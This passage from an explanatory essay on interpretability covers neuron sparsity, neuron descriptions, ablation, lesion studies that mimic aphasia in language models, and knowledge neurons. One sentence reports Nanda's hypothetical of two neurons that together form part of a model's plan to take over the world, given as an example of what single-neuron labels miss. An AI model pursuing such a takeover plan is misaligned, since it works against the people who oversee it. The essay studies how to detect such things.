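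This makes the model's code sparse, but a sparse code can still use each neuron for many things. In the two-of-eight code from the first section, only a quarter of the units are on at any time, yet each unit is used for seven concepts.

An average can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose that setting the weak activations to zero raised the model's error by 5 on one token in 10,000. The average error would rise by 0.0005, which is 0.025 per cent of an error of 2 and too small to notice among the 2.9 per cent. This relates to another of Nanda's worries, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. The behaviour that safety researchers most want to find may well be rare.

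All these figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, fixing the permitted rise in error at 2.9 per cent and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons they needed went up:

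| Family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

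inneratom-ai is a pseudonym, and this was its first post on the forum LessWrong, so the results have no reputation behind them. They are at least consistent with each other. Gemma 3's total number of neurons grows 36-fold, which together with the falling share gives the reported rise. The models are open and the rule is simple, so other people can check the figures, but until someone does, they deserve less weight than the rest of the evidence here.

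Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If the figures hold up, they count against his hope that this makes bigger models easier to follow, because explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model might involve 286,000 neurons, however clear each label is. The post does not test whether each neuron has one job, but its author promises a separate study of that.

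inneratom-ai also qualifies Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18 per cent. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in error. The model is still sparse, only less so.

A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model can look selective merely because the router sends it a narrow range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This explanation may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. It also can't explain the results of the Qwen3-32B audit, because that model is dense and has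 no router.

Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which came out before Goodfire's essay, traced the circuits behind language models' behaviour and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. This is useful independent support, but sparse autoencoders did poorly on data with known features, so matching them is not a very demanding test.

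However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the principal components of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, accounted for more of what the network did than its neurons did, and were also easier for people to understand. Principal components are the directions along which a network's activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and if Cammarata is right that architecture made InceptionV1's neurons messy, the same may be true of AlexNet. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the comparison on a recent model.

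### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activations and which later neurons used them, then grouped activations that worked in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations, which lie mostly in the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range, have a small number of functions.

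AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each one, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. In the detection test, a language model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy comparison. Anyone given the description "Colorado" could tell a passage about Denver from a random page just as well if the neuron really responded to mountains, or to American states. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

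The simulation test is stricter. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, within the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers then switched the neuron off, substituted the predicted values, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible substitute could repair. If switching off a neuron raised the error by 10 units and the best possible substitute could remove 8 of them, a score of 73 per cent would mean removing about 5.8 units, or 58 per cent of the total. A vague description would be unlikely to score this well, because the predictions have to match the strength of the activation as well as the topic.

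Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, though it may not cover everything that does. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, someone who knew only about Colorado could write a paragraph that strongly activates it without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

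Researchers' findings also depend on the texts they use, because a rare mode can't appear in a collection that never triggers it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asks how Goodfire's methods would do on gibberish, malicious prompts, the system prompts that tell a chatbot how to behave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters proposes that we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt. Detecting a Colorado neuron in a passage about Colorado doesn't obviously meet that standard. People would most need the descriptions for unusual text, though these points aren't evidence that the descriptions fail there.

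### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Most of this work starts from what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (23 November 2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see hacking and the Bible and call the neuron polysemantic, although it promotes the same word in both cases. The neuron also has a single working pole. Its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it promotes "John" by subtracting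 its output vector.

A neuron has one output vector, which its activation can only lengthen, shorten or reverse. If that vector were the sum of two unrelated directions, say "France" and "chess", the neuron would add both whenever it was positively active, and other neurons would have to cancel the one that was not needed. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This directly counters the worry that mixed neurons cause interference in later layers, but it depends on someone's judgement of which concepts are unrelated, and it does not show how many different inputs can activate the same neuron.

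Shone and Dunlap also found that when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. A label for what a neuron adds in layer 10 should therefore still mean much the same in layer 20. All layers add to the same residual stream, but a later layer could in principle use a different code from an earlier one, and previous research suggested that representations do change from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap studied how facts are recalled, they found them spread over many neurons that mostly represent related concepts.

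None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, by inneratom-ai's figures, and they all add vectors to a stream that is only thousands of numbers long. There are well over a hundred output vectors for every dimension, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has only one job. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models close to full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both places would create too much noise. She also notes that a recent method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata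 could be correct about neurons without the superposition hypothesis being wrong.

### What counts as one concept

In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the strings, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali, which also led back to "pr". He concludes that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't yet found the right explanation for it.

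He's right that this happens, but if every failure to find a single concept can be blamed on the observer, no neuron could count as evidence against him. Tigges and colleagues count the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes as having two modes, but "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so a determined reader could say that it has one concept. People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a unifying description is useful only if it excludes a lot and predicts the neuron's response to new inputs better than the list of separate meanings does. "V shape" may pass that test, since it covers pool tables and excludes snails, but nobody has yet shown that "-ado" does.

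Being easy to name isn't a good test of whether a neuron stands for a single concept either. Cammarata describes a neuron for the feeling of being proved right when something cheap outperforms an expensive rival. English has no word for this feeling, but the neuron may still have a single function. Conversely, the single word "John" can refer to the apostle or to the password cracker John the Ripper, and confusing the two in a later layer would be an error.

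The number of concepts a neuron stands for therefore depends on what one wants to know, and the 90 per cent and 1 per cent figures measure different things. The John neuron has two concepts if we count by its inputs and one if we count by its output. Several things trigger the "iy" neuron, though it has a single history. Someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm for hacking needs to know everything that activates it, since one that also responds to the Gospels would be a poor choice. Someone who only wants to predict the neuron's effect on the output can ignore the differences among its inputs.

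Some concepts may not divide neatly into units that single neurons could stand for. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and colours on smooth surfaces. On a loop, Tuesday is a position between Monday and Wednesday. If a neuron responded strongly to Tuesday and weakly to Monday and Wednesday, it could be described as standing for one concept, three concepts, or part of a single larger one, and its activations would fit all three descriptions.

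Even if every neuron had a single meaning, not every object would have its own neuron. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, its activation alone can't distinguish a cat from a car, so later layers have to combine it with other neurons, perhaps for fur or headlights. Cammarata says the network has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. Olah called this code composition. Each neuron stands for one property, and the network represents a cat as a pattern over many neurons that it also uses for other objects, so its knowledge of cats is distributed.

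Labels for single neurons also don't explain what neurons represent in combination. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons for each token in a layer, which gives 51,040 possible pairs, and labelling each neuron separately leaves all of these pairs unlabelled.

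## Removing neurons, and the comparison with brain damage

A label such as "Colorado" describes what activates a neuron. To test whether a model depends on that neuron, researchers switch it off and see what changes, a method called ablation. They can do the same with a single weight, an attention head or a whole layer. Since the 1860s, neurologists have inferred what parts of the brain do from the effects of damage in much the same way, and several groups have recently tested damaged language models for the symptoms seen in stroke patients.

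### What to put in place of the missing part

Each layer of a neural network needs a number from every neuron in the layer before it, so an experimenter who removes a neuron has to replace its activation with another number. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 on "The capital of France is", averages 6 over ordinary text, and adds half a point to the score for "Paris" for each unit of activation.

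| Replacement | New activation | Change in the score for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3.5 |
| The neuron's average | 6 | −0.5 |
| Its value on a sentence about soup | 4 | −1.5 |
| Its value on "The capital of Italy is" | 7 | 0 |

Setting the neuron to zero makes it look important, but most of the 3.5 points come from activity that is present on almost any text. Training adjusted the rest of the model to that steady background, so removing it may disrupt calculations unrelated to France. Replacing the activation with its average keeps the background and removes only what is unusual about this prompt. Using the value from the Italian prompt removes only what distinguishes France from Italy, and this neuron doesn't distinguish them. All four measurements are correct, but each measures the effect of a different change.

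None of the replacements is safe in every case. A neuron whose value is 10 on half of all tokens and 0 on the other half averages 5, a value it never takes. A value from another prompt is one the neuron does produce, but the rest of the network may then carry "France" while this neuron carries "Italy", a combination that no real text would cause. Researchers usually repeat the swap with many other prompts and average the results.

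Researchers can also damage a network's weights. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced weights with random numbers of the size normally used to start training. They thought setting the weights to zero was unrealistic, because injured brain regions often stay active after losing their function. A part with random weights sends noise to later layers, while one with zero weights sends nothing, so the two kinds of damage can have different effects in the same part of the network.

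### How much damage a network can take

Removing neurons at random usually makes a network worse gradually. A purely local code would produce the same gradual decline, so the decline doesn't show that the network's knowledge is distributed, although people often think it does. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts in 1,000 neurons, one fact per neuron. Removing a random tenth of the neurons wipes out 100 facts, removing a fifth wipes out 200, and the average score declines smoothly. Telling local and distributed codes apart requires looking at individual facts, as Hinton and colleagues did with individual words in their small network.

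Engineers have long removed weights deliberately to make networks smaller, which they call pruning. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun, Denker and Solla chose the weights whose loss would raise the error least. At the end of training, a tiny change to a weight hardly alters the error in either direction, so the harm from a larger change depends on how sharply the error curves upwards on either side. If h measures that curvature, setting a weight w to zero raises the error by about

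½ · h · w²

Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 raises the error by 1 unit. Removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.4 raises it by only 0.2, so the smaller weight is more important. To keep the calculation feasible, LeCun and colleagues assumed that the harm from removing several weights equals the sum of the harms from removing each alone. This assumption fails whenever one weight can compensate for the loss of another.

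Modern language models tolerate heavy pruning. Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) removed half of a model's 175 billion weights without retraining and with little loss in its predictions. The method also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, so this result doesn't show that half the weights were idle. A small average loss can also hide a larger loss of facts. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues found that models began to lose facts learned in training once more than about 30 per cent of the weights were removed, while their ability to use information in the prompt largely survived the removal of 60 to 70 per cent.

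A network can also make up for damage without any change to its weights. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time while a language model recalled facts, and found that later attention layers often contributed more to the right answer than before. For example, if the removed layer had been adding 3 points to the score for "Paris", the score might fall by only 1 because later layers added 2 more than before. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training and so encourages backups.

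Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect in several models when single attention heads were removed, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Part of the effect arises because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing its final scores. For example, if a vector has two parts at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, its total length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the second part to 0.8. If the first part is removed before rescaling, the second part ends up with length 1. That is a quarter larger, although no other part of the network did anything to compensate. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling could make up for as much as 30 per cent of a removed head's direct contribution.

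In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed a single weight from a model with about 7 billion. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its answers to multiple-choice questions were no better than guesses. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. This "super weight" produces one enormous activation early in the network, which persists through the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to words like "the". Random damage would seldom reveal such a weight, since removing 1 per cent of all weights at random misses it 99 times in 100. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites more recent studies in which removing a handful of neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise, although most attention heads can be removed with little loss.

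### What neurologists infer from damage

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent about thirty years looking for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. He taught rats to run mazes, cut out different amounts of cortex from different places, and tested the rats again. Their performance depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed and very little on where he had cut. In 1950 he reported that he had found no isolated trace.

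But a maze is a poor test for locating a memory. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the feel of its own turns, so it can manage without one of these. A larger cut is likely to remove more of them. Lashley would therefore have got his result even if each kind of cue had its own place in the cortex. The search later succeeded with a simpler memory. McCormick and Thompson reported in 1984 that destroying a small region of a rabbit's cerebellum abolished its learned blink to a sound, while the rabbit still blinked at a puff of air.

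Language seemed more localised from the start. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who seemed to understand a good deal but could say little except "tan". His left frontal lobe turned out to be damaged. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood poorly. Doctors still call these two patterns of language loss Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia.

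Suppose a patient with brain damage scores 40 per cent on a grammar test and 95 per cent on a test of word meanings. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. The damaged tissue may handle grammar, or the grammar test may just be harder, so that any damage would lower that score first. A second patient with the opposite scores makes a double dissociation, which rules out difficulty as the explanation, because nobody could lose word meanings and keep grammar if grammar were simply harder.

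A double dissociation still doesn't prove there are two modules. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, damaged a small network that linked written words to their meanings. One set of connections led from letters to a rough meaning, and another "cleaned up" the rough meaning into an exact one. Damage to the first set hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more. Yet both sets handled both kinds of word. Concrete words depended more on the clean-up because they had richer meanings in this network.

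### Aphasia-like symptoms in language models

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a dense model, OLMo, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model of the same depth. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked the neurons or experts by how heavily this training drew on them. They then damaged the top-ranked 0.5 to 2 per cent, which in OLMoE means at most about 20 of its 1,024 experts.

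They tested the models on the sections of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, that can be given as text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, within about a point of that cutoff. Damaging randomly chosen parts of the models lowered the score gradually, and damaging the same number of top-ranked parts lowered it considerably more.

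The random control matches the amount of damage, but not the importance of the damaged parts. Fine-tuning on any English conversation probably draws on neurons that matter for English in general, and damaging those would hurt more than damaging random ones, even if they had nothing to do with aphasia. A ranking based on healthy speech would have been a better comparison. The score also measures only severity, so Wang and colleagues rely on examples to distinguish the two types of aphasia. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with Broca-targeted damage answered "Yes", and OLMo with Wernicke-targeted damage answered "You are not an AI model."

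In OLMo, the two kinds of targeted damage eventually lowered the score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, Wernicke damage lowered it faster, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that language functions are more separated in mixture-of-experts models. The same gap would appear if the Wernicke list happened to include a few experts that matter for everything.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, counted individual symptoms. They took five models with about a billion weights each and damaged one of the seven weight matrices in one layer at a time. Four of the seven belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. The other three (gate, up and down) make up the MLP. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a matrix's weights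 to zero, and the undamaged model served as the baseline. Each model then answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored outputs from 2,528 lesions, or 44,527 without repeats.

MLP damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of responses and attention damage in 56.8 per cent. MLP damage produced more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage produced more false starts and garbled words. This difference in symptoms appeared in all three model families and persisted when the scorer was changed, but it was small. Across all symptoms, the two profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart, or 8.05 when the lesions were total.

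Some total lesions have identical effects. Zeroing all the gate weights or all the up weights makes every neuron's activation zero, and zeroing all the down weights stops the activations from reaching the residual stream, so in all three cases the MLP layer adds nothing. Zeroing the value or output matrix likewise makes attention add nothing, while zeroing the query or key matrix makes a token draw equally on all earlier tokens. Total lesions of the seven matrices therefore have only three different effects, which may explain much of Roll and colleagues' finding that query and key lesions resemble each other, as do value and output lesions.

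The effect of a lesion also depended on its depth. Damage to early layers caused most of the problems with meaning and grammar, damage a little past the middle caused most of the false starts, and damage beyond about 70 per cent of the way through had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that models do their most essential work early. But the effects of early damage also pass through every later layer, so they have more chances to do harm, whatever the damaged layer contains. In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and symptoms reappeared only when several layers were damaged together.

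Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, of which 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. Some of the model outputs in this comparison also came from intact models.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
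| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The loops may be partly due to how the models generated text. The models always chose the most probable next word, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that base models (models without training as assistants) loop under that rule even when intact. But the loops can't explain why the models almost never had trouble finding words. In a smaller set of texts checked by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people and only three in models. A rule for recognising the classical syndromes matched 50 of the 306 human texts and none of the 255 from models. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia result from how human brains are organised, and that language itself does not determine them.

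*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports a search for lesions that imitate a given type of aphasia. The researchers, from the University of Southern California, Berkeley and elsewhere, first trained a classifier to sort texts into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types grouped as one category, and "model scrambles" (broken output unlike any patient's). They then had a model retell Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and removed attention heads until the classifier gave the target aphasia type a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored every head whose removal was unnecessary.

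The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, across 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). Removing 101 heads turned one Llama-2 model's fluent Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." In the seven models used to compare search methods, human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the answers, so the successes weren't just due to the classifier's quirks.

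However, the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and over all 13 pairs the overlap was three times that expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93). This is far from a double dissociation, in which removing some heads would make answers only more Broca-like and removing others would make them only more Wernicke-like.

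The type of aphasia also failed to carry over to other prompts. When models with Broca or Wernicke lesions did the other task or answered new prompts, only 1 of 184 scored answers was of the intended type, although the answers were usually worse than an intact model's. By contrast, a patient with Broca's aphasia shows it both when describing a sandwich and when telling a story. The search found heads whose removal makes one particular answer resemble Broca's aphasia, but this does not show that those heads are responsible for grammar in general.

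The same team produced the intended type of aphasic speech more often without damaging the model. They averaged a model's residual stream over patients' transcripts, subtracted the average over healthy speakers' transcripts, and added the resulting direction to an intact model while it generated text. In the models tested both ways, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, against 1 of 139 after lesions. A model can therefore produce aphasic speech of a fairly consistent type without having lost anything, just as it can imitate a Scottish accent in writing.

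### From "F fails without X" to "F is in X"

Neurologists and ablation researchers often argue that removing X destroys F, so F is in X. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The system does F with X in place and fails at F with X removed.
2. The removal took away what X contributes to F and did F no other harm.
3. If F fails for lack of what X contributes, then F is in X.

Whether F has failed depends on how widely one tests it. The October lesions pass on the prompt that the team used in the search and fail on nearly every other prompt. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording met the same problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), where they tried neuroscience's methods on a system that people already fully understand. They simulated the chip from early home computers such as the Apple I and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether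 the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games, and some of these stopped only Donkey Kong. Nothing in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, so it would be a mistake to conclude, by the argument above, that these are Donkey Kong transistors. The chip's transistors carry out small operations such as adding two digits, and one game fails alone when it relies on an operation that the others don't need. With thirty games instead of three, many of the transistors that seemed specific to one game would presumably have been needed by several.

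The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain or a language model. A game's instructions are in memory, separate from the processor, whereas a network's weights hold both what it knows and how it computes. A single transistor may also be too small to have a function worth naming, and Jonas and Kording might have learned more by removing whole blocks, such as the circuit that adds. Still, they could check their method against a known answer, which researchers studying brains can't do, and the method didn't find that answer.

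"F needs X" also doesn't imply "F is in X" when X only supplies something that F needs, like the attention head in the first section's invented model. The super weight is a clear example in a real model. Everything the model can do depends on this one number, but nobody thinks the number contains English grammar and the capitals of Europe.

Switching off a brain region during training, rather than after it, can sometimes show whether the region stores a memory or only carries the signals needed to express it. In *Localization of a Memory Trace in the Mammalian Brain*, Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993) used a drug to switch off parts of the rabbit's blink circuit temporarily while training rabbits to blink at a sound. Rabbits with the cerebellar region off learned nothing and had to start from the beginning once the drug wore off. Rabbits with a relay further along the circuit off didn't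 blink during training either, but they blinked at the sound as soon as the drug wore off, so they had learned normally and been unable to show it. Destroying either part after training would have stopped the blink, so that method alone couldn't have shown which part was needed for learning.

People also draw the reverse conclusion, that if removing X changes nothing, F is not in X. Redundancy makes this unreliable. In the invented model, 400 neurons are for the capital of France, but none of them seems to matter by itself. Testing combinations would reveal their importance, but there are 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million triples to test. Self-repair causes a similar problem, since a head can contribute to the intact model's output and still seem useless when removed.

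The assumption that removal does no other harm is the hardest to check, because an ablated network can enter states that training never produced. If the model then fails, the cause may be the loss of what X contributed, or it may be the unfamiliar state itself. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion's effects as a stress test, and don't claim that the effects show what the part normally does. They got similar results when they replaced the weights with their averages, but the weights in a large matrix usually average close to zero, so this may hardly differ from setting them to zero.

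The October experiments suggest that these states are unpredictable. Restoring one missing head while the model read the prompt usually ended the imitation of aphasia, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13 per cent were healthy speech. If each head had contributed a separate piece of grammar, restoring one should have made the model slightly better. Removing a random direction from the residual stream ended the imitation almost as reliably as removing the aphasia direction, and both mostly produced scrambles.

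Researchers can partly check the result of removing a neuron by trying different replacement values for its activation. If the model fails when they set the activation to zero, but not when they use its average or its value on another prompt, the failure probably has more to do with the zero than with the neuron. This check is as necessary for so-called knowledge neurons, which researchers knock out to suppress particular facts, as it is for attention heads.

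### How far the comparison with brains goes

Ablation has practical advantages over studying brain damage. An experimenter can choose exactly what to remove, record every activation before and after, then restore the original weights and start again. Roll and colleagues could compare each of their 2,528 lesioned models with the same model undamaged. A neurologist usually has no test results from before a stroke, and can't choose where it occurs or repeat it in the same brain.

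Brains also reorganise after an injury, and patients recover some language over the following months, so a test given a year later measures the damage and the recovery together. In a network, self-repair happens while the model processes a single prompt and doesn't change the weights, so the model is just as damaged on the next prompt. Lasting recovery requires someone to retrain the network. Wang and colleagues did this in a 2025 study by freezing the damaged experts and retraining the intact ones on everyday dialogues, and they report that the model regained part of its lost ability. The retraining supplied fresh examples of English, so the intact experts may have learned some of this ability then, and the result doesn't show that they already had it.

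Real neurons may be less specialised than artificial ones. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* reports that researchers analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex and found that most had no single clearly defined role. The mice had been turning a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen for a reward of water. The study appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2026.

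In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, an earlier version of the study, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each neuron's activity followed eight variables, including the side the image appeared on, the mouse's choice, the speed of the wheel and whether the mouse was licking. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. If neurons came in specialised types, the profiles within a region should form clumps, so the researchers compared them with random profiles that had the same averages and correlations. The real profiles were more clumped than the random ones in only a few regions, all of them primary sensory areas.

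Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, calls specialised neurons "the exceptions" in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Other scientists had seen so many of them partly because they often recorded with a single electrode, which can miss the quieter and less selective cells nearby, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Fusi also told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations. On average, the eight variables accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, so a neuron that looks like a generalist in this task could still have a speciality that the task didn't test.

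Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in a language model have one main job may not conflict with the mouse study, because the two measured different things. The mouse study had only eight variables, so neurons that each followed a single variable would have to form clumps. A language model has far more properties to represent, so every neuron could specialise in a different one and no two profiles would be alike. Applying the mouse study's method to such a model would reveal no types, even though every neuron would count as a specialist in the audit.

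The mouse neurons did form groups when the researchers pooled several regions, and a neuron's responses were often enough to tell which region it came from. This fits the arrangement that Hinton and colleagues proposed in 1986, with specialised regions and distributed patterns inside them. It also helps to explain how a stroke can take away one ability and spare others even if few single neurons are specialists, because a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue and neighbours in the cortex tend to do related work. The order of neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights does not change the model's output. Removing the first 500 neurons of a layer is therefore no more like a stroke than removing 500 at random.

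## Where a fact is located in a language model

Researchers looking for a fact inside a language model usually split it into a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to identify the country, combine it with the relation, and raise the score of the right word. Each step could depend on a single neuron or on thousands. Work published in 2021 and 2022 placed facts in the MLP layers and led people to think of facts as having specific locations.

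### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that each MLP neuron works like an entry in a lookup table. Its incoming weights are the key, and its outgoing weights are the value:

MLP output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + f(x · k₃)v₃ + …

Here x is the token's vector, the k's are keys, the v's are values and f is the nonlinearity. If a neuron's key matched questions about the French capital and its value raised the score of "Paris", that neuron would hold the fact by itself. The formula is the ordinary arithmetic of an MLP layer, written out neuron by neuron, and it holds even for a network of random numbers. Whether a network has neurons that hold facts in this way therefore depends on what its keys and values contain.

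Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, and showed human readers the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. The readers found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Early neurons mostly matched wording, and later ones matched topics. Each neuron also promotes certain words as the next word, but even in the upper layers, the word it promoted most was the one that actually followed its strongest passage in at most about 3.5 per cent of cases. That is far above chance but far too low for a useful lookup table. In at least 68 per cent of examples, the word a whole layer favoured was not the favourite of any single neuron in it. The paper mostly found many neurons adding up to an answer that none of them gave alone, though people often cite it for the idea that facts sit in particular neurons.

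### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They studied BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks in sentences, and scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value A and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

score = ∫ (∂P/∂a) da, from a = 0 to a = A

If only that neuron changes, as in the paper's formula, the integral equals P with the neuron on minus P with it off. A neuron whose removal lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.42 scores 0.08. The score is therefore a form of zero ablation and has the same weaknesses.

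"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" defines a fact's knowledge neurons as the high-scoring neurons that recur across different wordings of the fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Two facts with the same relation shared more than one knowledge neuron on average, while two with different relations hardly ever shared any, so some of the neurons for France's capital may be for capitals in general.

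A 29 per cent fall takes a probability from 0.50 to about 0.36, so the model may well still answer "Paris". Niu, Liu and colleagues found in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) that editing the neurons shifted the probabilities but not enough to change the model's answers. They also applied the method to grammar. English has "this book" but "these books", and the method found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. It may therefore find neurons that favour a word in certain contexts, regardless of why the word belongs there.

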